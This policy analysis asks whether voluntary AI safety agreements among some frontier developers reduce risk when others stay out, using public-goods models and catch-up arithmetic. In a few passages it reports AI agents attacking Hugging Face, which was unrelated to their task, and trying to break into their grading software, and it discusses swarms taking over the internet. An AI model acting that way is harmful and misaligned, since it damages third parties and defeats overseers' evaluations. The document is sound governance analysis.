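# Whether AI safety agreements reduce risk when some leading developers stay out

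## Agreements among some AI developers, and who stayed out

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems have made a series of voluntary joint agreements on safety. They have promised to test new models before release, publish policies on dangerous capabilities, bring in independent auditors and tell one another about new threats. No agreement so far has included every company that could build such systems. Some companies refused to join, and others were not asked.

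The *frontier* is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time. A *partial agreement* is a safety commitment made jointly or in parallel by some, but not all, of the developers able to build models at or near the frontier. A *member* is a developer that has joined. An *outsider* is a developer at or near the frontier that has not joined, and a *holdout* is an outsider that was invited and refused.

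Whether a partial agreement reduces risk depends on how it compares with having no agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period is 10 per cent with no agreement and 3 per cent with an agreement that everyone joins. A partial agreement that lowers the chance to 8 per cent is worth having even though most of the danger remains, but one that raises it to 11 per cent is not. The 3 per cent figure matters here only if the partial agreement makes the full one more or less likely.

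The 10 per cent baseline also needs care, because companies may take precautions without an agreement. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps in the most recent American accord. Steps that members would have taken anyway should not be counted as effects of an agreement. Governments may also impose rules if there is no agreement. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that a public turn to safety may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. If so, the baseline should include some chance of that crackdown.

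Supporters of partial agreements argue that a developer's precautions make its own systems less dangerous whatever its rivals do, and that restraint by the leaders delays the frontier at least until the followers catch up. They add that legislators can later turn tested promises into law, and that once one company uses a safeguard daily, the others have less excuse not to. Opponents reply that outsiders gain the customers, staff and capital that cautious members give up, which leads members to loosen their own promises. They also argue that the public wrongly assumes a signed agreement has solved the problem, and that a safety pledge makes a race that ought to stop look respectable. Some opponents think such agreements restrain developers too much. According to Berkowitz, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who answered the latest calls for a slowdown by warning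 that it would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Other opponents think the agreements include too few participants. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* holds that if the risks are as large as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, describes them, governance cannot be limited to one coalition of democracies, and it proposes a United Nations process on verification instead. Nearly all of these claims could be true together, so the dispute is mostly about which effects are larger.

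### Four kinds of demand

The word "agreement" covers promises of very different kinds, and an outsider does not damage them equally.

Agreements that limit pace are weakened most when some developers stay out. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily stopping. Members of a pacing agreement want to slow the frontier, but the most advanced developer sets the frontier, so a single outsider who overtakes the members moves it forward. A member that slows down for six months also loses six months of its lead over every developer that did not, so each member has reason to watch the outsiders closely and to leave early.

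When an agreement requires safeguards before release, the effect of a developer staying out depends on the danger. A safeguard might be a filter that stops a model from helping with a cyberattack, or a round of tests that the model must pass before customers can use it. A criminal blocked by one company's filter can still get help if an outsider sells an equally capable model without the filter. But if a developer prevents its own system from breaking into other people's computers during training, a careless rival cannot undo that protection. The remaining risk is that the rival's own system causes an accident.

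Outside testing and disclosure produce information about a company's model that stays true and useful no matter how many other companies refuse to take part. Refusals leave gaps in that information, which are worrying because a company with something to hide has more reason than most to stay out. Testing can also put members at a disadvantage, because if each test delays a release by some weeks, an untested rival gets to market first.

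Of the four, sharing safety information is the least weakened when a developer stays out. If members tell one another about a new way to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, they can all fix the fault without the outsider. An outsider that misses the warning mostly harms itself and its own users, and it would get the warning too if the members published what they found. But sharing is difficult because knowledge about making models safe can overlap with knowledge about making them capable, which companies guard.

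So it makes little sense to ask whether a holdout ruins an agreement without first asking what the agreement was for.

### The main agreements

The table lists five agreements in date order. Only the European code has a regulator. The European Commission, through its AI Office, monitors whether signatories follow the code and can fine companies that breach the underlying law.

| Agreement | Main demands | Members | Notable absentees |
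|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Internal and external testing before release; sharing of information on risks; protection of models against theft; public reports on capabilities and limits | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; eight more in September 2023, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia; Apple in 2024 | xAI; all Chinese developers |
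| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Joint safety research, shared good practice, exchange of safety information | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from 2024 | xAI and all Chinese developers, as of the 2024 enlargement |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | A published safety framework; thresholds for intolerable risk; no development or deployment of a model if safeguards cannot keep it below them | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu; a few later, including Nvidia and MiniMax | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
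| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Transparency and copyright measures; for the most capable models, risk assessment, outside evaluation and incident reports | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others; xAI for the safety and security chapter only | Meta, which refused; the leading Chinese developers |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls; an internal team to check them; an external auditor; a board committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon; all Chinese developers |

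The 2023 commitments and the Forum cover almost only testing, disclosure and information sharing, the demands that hold up best when a developer stays out. The Seoul commitments went further. Each company promised to publish a *safety framework*, a policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and to hold back any model whose risks it could not bring under its own threshold. The promise to hold back models is a conditional limit on pace, and each company chooses its own threshold. The list of members has grown since the summit. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of early 2025, Anthropic counted "over 16" companies with such commitments. It also asked governments to enforce the transparency of the plans, which suggests that at least one member did not think the promises were enough.

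The European code is unusual because it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which apply whether or not they sign. Meta is the clearest example of a holdout in the table. It received the same invitation as everyone else and declined in July 2025, when its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that in his view went beyond the Act. By refusing, Meta gave up only the convenience of using the code to show compliance. xAI, the developer that Elon Musk founded, signed the chapter on safety and security but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

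Only three companies (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) belong to all five agreements. Meta joined the first three, refused the European code and then drafted the Accord of 2026. xAI was only days old when the first White House commitments appeared, and it joined the Seoul commitments within a year. Microsoft and Amazon joined every agreement until the Accord. A company is therefore an outsider only to a particular agreement, and companies don't divide into fixed careful and careless groups. Chinese developers come closest to a permanent outside group. They were left out of the American agreements from the start, although Zhipu and later MiniMax joined the Seoul commitments, and Chinese companies have made some commitments at home.

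Some developers have also made testing agreements with the US government. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, announced agreements on research, testing and evaluation with two developers, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that those three companies later agreed to show early versions of their models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. Microsoft has therefore agreed to outside testing of its models, although it stayed out of the Accord.

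A developer may also be outside an agreement without having refused to join, since it can hardly reject rules it has not seen. In August 2026 the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to settle how it would treat frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the resulting rulebook stayed private.

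### The call to pace the frontier

Until the summer of 2026, the industry's joint promises barely covered the speed of AI development. The first large public push on speed came from employees in July 2026, when 1,171 people at frontier AI companies put their names to the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that each company and each country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

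The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They asked for these tools because, if competition prevents each developer from slowing alone, developers need a way to slow together and to check that the others have done so. Some signers wanted the companies to begin sooner. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like to see laboratories design such mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government became involved.

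Senior leaders at AI developers appear near the top of the list of signatories. They include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division; and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Amodei also signed.

Two months later Amodei made a proposal of his own, and he gives two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first, he writes, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task, and tried to break into the software that graded them. Little damage resulted, but Amodei fears that in six to twelve months a more capable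 swarm with the same inclinations could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked machines.

He also explains why he did not ask for this in 2023, when others did. He thinks developers could have done little with the extra time, because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. Current models misbehave in instructive ways, and he believes even a year or two of more study before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

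The plan has three steps, and each brings in a wider circle of participants.

1. Every frontier company gives *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors such as the non-profit METR, continuing access inside the company similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and alone, and called on governments to require it of the rest.
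2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult and will need government support. Competition law is the likely obstacle, since it looks with suspicion on rivals who agree to produce less.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

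The second step is a promise to go slower, and no company can trust a rival's promise to do so without someone inside the rival's building. The first step puts someone there, so it makes sense to take it first, though the order is not strict.

Even a complete second step would leave out Chinese developers, and Amodei accepts that this limits what it can do. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, the Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He hopes to gain a year or two, but if the lead is shorter than that, then by his own reasoning coordination among democracies cannot gain that much time, and the plan depends on the third step, the one he is least sure of.

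Berkowitz lists the replies, which came within hours, on Saturday 12 September. Musk, who had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause and whose AI company now belongs to SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and the details needed working through. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, everyone would know that this was a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season manoeuvre.

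Sacks's challenge is a fair but harsh test. The employees' statement had said that companies cannot easily slow down alone, so a company that fails the test may be insincere or may simply find it too hard to slow down alone. Altman offered a partial answer at the end of the month. AP reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and that Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". One company's decision about its own models, which it can reverse at any time, falls well short of the coordination in Amodei's second step.

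Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia are not among that Saturday's endorsers. In August, Zuckerberg had called President Donald Trump to object to a plan for a national AI regulator and argue that any appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relays a report by Business Insider. That call came before Amodei's essay, so it was not a reply to it. The closest Zuckerberg and Huang came to replying was the document they brought to the White House two weeks later.

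AP reported that on 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. Asked about cooperation with China, he said, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Trump treats the American lead as a reason to leave things as they are, whereas Amodei treats it as leaving room for caution.

### The White House Accord

On the same day, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general.) The idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, as first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, Huang gathered support for it, and administration officials helped shape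 the wording, according to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026).

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the operative clauses. They commit each company to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they are to ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
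- An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone repairs whatever fails.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and acknowledged that it may make sense to write the steps into law over time.

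The text covers safeguards, outside checks and some sharing of good practice. It sets no limit on the pace of development, the measure that developers who stay out can most easily defeat. Amodei had called for such a limit two weeks earlier. He signed anyway and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to AP.

The third layer loosely resembles his embedded evaluators. The clause doesn't specify how often the auditor visits or how much the auditor may see. An evaluator who works on site would satisfy it, and perhaps so would a firm that reviews documents once a year. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The public could therefore be unable to compare two members even if both comply.

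Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but neither signed. The heads of the chip designer AMD and the software company Palantir also attended and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. "Outsider" is a safer word than "holdout" for Microsoft and Amazon, because published accounts do not establish that either company was invited to sign and declined. Their attendance is only some evidence of an invitation.

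Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it had no penalties or timetable at the signing, as Stan noted. A week later he set up a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the force is to put the Accord into practice, and that Clayton may let the industry's leaders create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

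The Accord gained deadlines on 3 December 2026, when officials met all six companies, according to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its own external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same January date for its first review of compliance, which is looser wording than for the other deadlines. The December statement, as CNA reports it, sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

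## Which dangers shrink when only some developers take precautions

Under nearly all of the Accord's provisions, each company's own staff, auditor and board oversee its models. How much this protects the public depends on how one company's precautions combine with another's carelessness, which can happen in several ways.

Economists met the same problem in studying public goods, such as flood protection, which everyone in an area enjoys whether or not they helped pay. They had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer set out two other rules. Under the *weakest-link* rule, everyone gets as much as the smallest contributor provides, and under the *best-shot* rule, as much as the largest provides. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three rules with a city's defences. If the strength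 of the city wall depends on all the work that went into it, effort adds up. If the wall varies in height, attackers climb over its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

AI poses dangers of all three kinds. It also poses one that Hirshleifer's rules do not cover, in which the risk depends on how far the most capable model is ahead of safety knowledge.

### Accidents add up

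Suppose any developer's systems could cause a catastrophe by accident, whatever the other developers do. The *hazard* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Hazards from separate developers add together, and each accumulates over time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, converts a cumulative hazard H into a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which is a chance of about 11 per cent.

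The table applies this formula to three members and two outsiders over one year. The hazards are invented.

| Each of three members | Each of two outsiders | Total hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.07 | 6.8% |
| 0 | 2% | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| 1% | 6% | 0.15 | 13.9% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 0.135 | 12.6% |
| 0 | 6% | 0.12 | 11.3% |

If three of five developers join an agreement and halve their hazard, the chance of catastrophe falls from 9.5 to 6.8 per cent when all five are equally dangerous at the start. When each outsider is initially six times as dangerous as a member, the chance falls only from 13.9 to 12.6 per cent. Before the cuts, the members produce 60 per cent of the hazard in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. Coverage should therefore mean the members' share of the hazard, since counting signatures can be badly misleading. If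 that share is c, and the members cut their own hazard by a fraction r, the total hazard falls from H to H(1 − cr).

Extra care by members cannot make up for careless outsiders, because no company can reduce its own hazard below zero. Varian's wall is different because one hard worker can do a lazy neighbour's share. With the reckless outsiders in the table, the chance would still be 11.3 per cent even if members eliminated their own hazard. It would be the same if one outsider halved its hazard and nobody else did anything. These calculations also assume that the outsiders' hazard stays fixed when members take precautions, but it may rise if customers and staff move to them.

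*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for frontier AI, also observes that the odds of a catastrophic error rise with the number of actors who could make one. Limits on each company's risk can therefore leave the total risk high. Gan cites a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to let each frontier company run an existential risk of at most 1 per cent a month, as judged by outside assessors. If five companies each ran that maximum risk and their risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe over a year would be 45 per cent, even though every company complied.

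The best real example of a summed danger is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It was an accident in OpenAI's own systems, not a crime a customer committed with them, so tighter containment at OpenAI could have prevented it whatever its rivals did. OpenAI already belonged to the four agreements that came before the Accord. The incident therefore suggests that members produce a real part of the hazard, which supports the value of coverage. It also suggests that joining does not remove the hazard, which counts against the agreements of the time. The incident is weak evidence of how the hazard divides among companies, because a developer with weaker monitoring might have a similar accident and never notice.

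### Misuse goes to the least guarded model

Deliberate misuse differs from accidents because people who want to cause harm can choose which model to use. Kovenock and Roberson, who model attacks on networks of targets, quote the Irish Republican Army's statement after it failed to kill the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher: "We only have to be lucky once." A defender has to protect every point because an attacker needs to find only one gap.

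Misuse follows the weakest-link rule, so the public is only as well protected as the available model that resists misuse least. Only models capable of the harmful task count, because a model that cannot help to design a weapon is no use to an attacker, however poorly its developer guards it. An outsider's missing safeguard starts to matter when the outsider releases a model as capable as the members' own.

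Members' safeguards reduce risk until an outsider releases an equivalent model without them. Suppose that open access to some dangerous capability creates a hazard of 0.5 per cent a month. Over two years the cumulative hazard is 0.12, which gives an 11.3 per cent chance of harm. If every member filters its model and an outsider releases an unfiltered equivalent after eight months, the hazard lasts only sixteen months, and the chance over the two years falls to 7.7 per cent. From the ninth month onwards, the filters no longer reduce the monthly hazard. The benefit of the delay depends on how long it lasts and whether anyone uses it to prepare.

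The strict weakest-link rule is probably too pessimistic, because not everyone who misuses AI will compare models first. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his original article, describes cases in between by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Equal weights produce the ordinary sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution produces the weakest link. Misuse of AI plausibly falls between these, close to the weakest link. A patient, organised group will look for the least guarded model, but an impulsive person may try only the assistant already on his phone, and its filter can still stop him if its developer has joined the agreement.

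Potential victims can also protect themselves. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a stretch of sea dyke, so the lowest stretch determines how well the whole island is protected. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a nervous islander can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the border with his careless neighbour. This costs more. On Brooks's square island with two owners, separate protection takes five sides' worth of dyke, while a joint scheme needs four. Similarly, a hospital can harden its computers against attackers who use a model from a developer outside the agreement. Its safety then no longer depends on the least careful developer, but it pays for protection that a safeguard built in by the developer might have provided more cheaply for everyone.

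Varian also explains why protection tends to settle at a low level when it depends on the weakest link. Nobody gains by building their part of a wall above its lowest point, so in the best stable outcome everyone matches the party with the least to gain from safety relative to its cost. Likewise, a member of a safety agreement gains no added protection by keeping an expensive filter once an equivalent unfiltered model appears.

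### The frontier and the two kinds of hazard

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a danger that depends only on the leading firm. Two firms each choose how fast to advance, from a full stop to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed below that maximum. There is no risk while the more capable firm's model is at or below the threshold. Once the model is above it, both firms face a shared risk of disaster that stays the same or rises as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

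In this model, the effect of an agreement depends heavily on which developer joins. An agreement among everyone except the leader does not change the hazard. If the leader joins, a careless follower adds no hazard while it remains behind, but the leader's restraint no longer reduces the hazard once the follower overtakes the leader.

In an invented example of this effect, a racing developer gains one unit of capability a month, while the safety threshold rises by half a unit. The leader, which has joined the agreement, is ten units above the threshold. Each unit above it adds 0.1 percentage points to the monthly hazard, which therefore starts at 1 per cent. An outsider is six units behind the leader. If the leader pauses, the outsider takes six months to catch up. The threshold rises by three units in that time, so the monthly hazard falls to 0.7 per cent, whereas it would have climbed to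 1.3 per cent if the leader had kept racing. Over the six months, the hazard adds up to 5.1 per cent instead of 6.9 per cent. The outsider then passes the leader, and the monthly hazard starts to rise again.

The danger continued during the pause because the leader's existing model was still above the threshold. This continuing danger is *state hazard*, the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in use. *Step hazard* is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes the distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its example of a risk that builds up over time is asteroid strikes, and its example of a risky step is the creation of the first superintelligence. Gan treats every advance of the frontier as a small step with its own hazard.

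The two hazards respond differently to a slowdown. Gan points out that slower progress spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard as it was. Say that reaching some level of capability carries a total step hazard of 0.10 and that state hazard is 0.005 a month. Getting there in one year costs 0.16. Getting there in two years costs 0.22, which is worse, unless people learn something useful in the extra year. If the extra research halves both hazards, the two-year route costs 0.11. (That is generous to the slower route, because knowledge builds up gradually and cannot protect the months before anyone has it.)

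Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use similar reasoning to argue for speed, because faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that when risky technology already exists, the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. Their argument concerns technology in general. It is a good reply to the view that standing still is automatically safe, but it does not show that a slowdown with serious safety research would fail.

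The value of restraint depends on how much protection safety research provides, which Gan notes nobody has measured. In his scenario, a laboratory that gives all its computing power to safety research needs 2.9 months to halve the hazard of its models. He derives that figure from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and it could easily be far off.

Both models also leave out the danger that followers may create. Fudenberg and Koh let only the most capable model create risk, and Gan ties step hazard to movements of the frontier. Yet a careless follower that trains an equally powerful model a year later may create the same danger again, particularly if it has not learned the leader's safety methods. Accidents at followers then add to accidents at the leader, and the table's arithmetic applies again.

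### Protection that one developer can supply

Some safety work helps people whether or not the developer they use has joined an agreement. If a member's model finds a flaw in widely used software and the member helps to fix it, everyone who installs the fix is safer, including against attackers who use an outsider's model. This is the best-shot rule, under which one capable contributor can be enough. Varian reports Hirshleifer's result that efficient provision in such cases generally involves only the contributors with the lowest costs. An outsider's absence therefore does little harm as long as some member is good at the work.

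Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company bears the cost of its precautions but cannot capture all the benefit. Best-shot goods are especially prone to undersupply because each contributor can hope that another will do the whole job. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on human subjects and found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The subjects' choices strongly confirmed the theory when they took turns, but they got only part of the way to the ideal result when they chose at the same time. Even a small agreement can help by settling which member does what.

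Published safety methods protect the public less reliably than software repairs, because they work only if other developers use them. When outsiders do use them, the effect can be large. In the table's example with reckless outsiders, suppose the members have already halved their own hazard and then publish a method that cuts each outsider's hazard by a quarter. This removes 0.03 from the total hazard, twice as much as the members' own precautions removed, and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 12.6 to 10.0 per cent. Blomquist and colleagues warn that the overlap between safety and capability is a drawback here too, because a published method could also help an outsider catch up.

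### Where the main dangers belong

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) distinguishes accidents and misuse from risks that arise from AI's wider effects on society, which it calls structural risks, such as job losses and military conflict. A company's precautions about its own models reduce these structural risks least. The other dangers have to be classified individually, and several fall under more than one rule.

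The risk of losing control of AI systems adds up across developers to the extent that each can lose control of its own. The risk also grows as systems become more capable. Amodei fears that a later swarm of AI systems might take over much of the internet. If only the most capable systems could do this, the leading developer's precautions matter most, and an agreement gains little for now by covering a distant follower.

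A developer's own agents may break into other people's computers, as OpenAI's did, and each company that improves its controls reduces that danger. Criminals may also use models for cyberattacks, and they can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. But defenders can use members' models to find and repair weaknesses in the months before an equally capable model without safeguards appears, so delaying criminals' access may produce lasting protection.

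Biological misuse is closer to a pure weakest-link danger. A group might need only one sufficiently helpful model to carry out an attack, and it can choose the one with the weakest safeguards. If a developer outside the agreement publishes its model for anyone to download, it cannot take the copies back. Defence is also slower, because people have to develop, manufacture and distribute vaccines, whereas a software fix can spread within days. The same eight-month delay is therefore likely to provide less lasting protection against a pathogen than against a cyberattack.

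The risk of model theft depends largely on who has a model worth stealing. As long as only members of an agreement have models with a given capability, thieves can steal it only from them, so outsiders' poor security doesn't matter for that capability. Protection is then only as good as the security of the least secure member. Once an outsider builds an equivalent model, thieves have another target. Theft also undoes precautions against misuse, since a thief who runs a stolen model on his own machines avoids the filters and monitoring on the developer's service.

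### If one catastrophe is enough

Some people conclude that partial coverage is worthless because a single catastrophe anywhere would harm everyone. They are largely right about weakest-link dangers once an equivalent system without safeguards is available.

Precautions taken by only some developers still reduce the risk from accidents. A year is safe only if no developer has a catastrophe, so the chance of a safe year is the product of each developer's chance of avoiding one. If three members of an agreement each cut their annual risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of a safe year rises by about 3 per cent of its previous value, whether the outsiders are careful or reckless. The absolute gain is smaller when the outsiders are very dangerous, but it never becomes zero.

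A better argument for pessimism about accidents is that developers may share the same danger. The table assumes small, independent risks. Suppose instead that there is a 90 per cent chance that current methods of controlling AI are sound, in which case no developer has a catastrophe, and a 10 per cent chance that they are badly wrong, in which case each of five developers has a hazard of 1.0 over the year. The overall chance of catastrophe is 9.9 per cent, nearly the same as in the table's first row. But if three members now halve their hazard, it falls only to 9.7 per cent, because if the methods are wrong, the other two developers would very probably cause a catastrophe anyway. In that situation, members could reduce the risk far more by discovering the fault and convincing the outsiders of it than by taking more care over their own systems.

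## How long restraint by leading developers delays the frontier

Pacing agreements aim to give members the time they need to find any fault that all developers' methods share. While the members slow down or stop, any developers outside the agreement continue and close the gap. Once the most advanced outsider catches up, its progress determines how fast the frontier advances.

The length of the delay therefore depends on the *catch-up time*, the number of months the nearest outsider would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. This can be much longer than the *raw lead*, which is how many months ago the leader was where the outsider is now. An outsider six months behind may need much more than six months to catch up, because some of its progress comes from the leader's published work, released models, outputs or staff (*diffusion*), and a leader that has stopped produces nothing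 new to copy.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that rules for American companies alone would also slow Chinese companies, which would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distil. Distilling a model means training another model on its outputs.

### The follower model

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) expresses this idea as a small model with one leader and one follower. He wrote it for two rival countries, but the same arithmetic applies to an agreement's members and the closest developer outside it.

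Let G be the gap in capability between the two. Each month the follower gains *a* from its own research, and diffusion closes a share *d* of the gap, so the follower's speed is *a* + *d*G. Suppose the leader stops. The gap then shrinks at exactly the follower's speed. As it shrinks there is less left to copy, so the diffusion term shrinks too, while *a* stays the same. The follower's speed therefore falls over time, and after t months it is

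(*a* + *d*G) e^(−*d*t),

where G is the gap at the moment the leader stopped. The follower draws level when it has nothing left to copy and its speed has dropped to *a*. Setting the expression equal to *a* and solving for the time gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u) / *d*, where u = *d*G / *a*.

The ratio u is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate of progress from its own research, both measured when the leader stops. If u is 4, the follower was gaining four units of progress from the leader for every unit it produced itself.

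To compare T with the raw lead, suppose the follower was keeping pace before the stop. Both developers were then moving at *a* + *d*G, so the raw lead is G / (*a* + *d*G), the time needed to cover the gap at the old speed. After the stop the follower has to cover the same distance at a falling speed, which takes longer. Dividing one by the other gives

T / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

This ratio is 1 when there is no diffusion and rises without limit as diffusion becomes more important. So a leader whose followers depend heavily on diffusion can stop for longer than its raw lead suggests without being overtaken.

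### A worked example

If the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is twelve, the ratio of catch-up time to raw lead is 2. That requires u to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress. If the old pace is one unit of capability a month, the gap is six units. The follower's own research then contributes about 0.2 units a month, and diffusion closes about 13 per cent of the gap each month.

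| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap (units) | Follower's speed (units a month) | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The follower covers a little over four of the six units in the first six months and the rest in the next six. After that it has nobody to copy and moves at about a fifth of the old pace. A milestone that the leader would have reached six months after the stop is still six units away, so the follower needs another 29.5 months to get there. It arrives about 41.5 months after the stop, a delay of almost three years.

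That figure assumes that the members never restart, even after an outsider has passed them. If they return to full speed as soon as the outsider catches up, the milestone arrives after eighteen months, and the delay equals the catch-up time of one year. The members would also pull ahead again, because the outsider is weak without them, and would lead by almost five units a year after restarting. So if the members are unwilling to fall behind, one year is the more realistic estimate of how long a complete stop would delay the milestone.

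Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. A raw lead of six months looks far too short for that, but if outsiders would take twelve months to catch up, the delay would reach the bottom of his range. The case for his plan therefore depends partly on how much the outsiders rely on diffusion.

### Slowing down without being overtaken

Members need not stop altogether, and the same model shows how slow a leader can afford to be.

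If the leader advances at a steady speed v, the gap grows at rate v and shrinks at rate *a* + *d*G, settling at (v − *a*) / *d*, where the two rates are equal. If v is at least *a*, the speed of the follower's own research, the gap never reaches zero and the follower never overtakes the leader. If v is smaller than *a*, the follower eventually passes the leader, unless the leader reaches its goal first.

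In the worked example, a leader that slows to half its old pace keeps a permanent lead of about 2.2 units and reaches the milestone after twelve months instead of six. If it slows to about a fifth, which is the follower's own research speed, it takes 29.5 months and is still just ahead when it arrives. If it slows to a tenth, it loses its lead after about sixteen months. So steady, very slow progress can delay the milestone longer than a complete stop followed by a restart, while keeping the members in front throughout.

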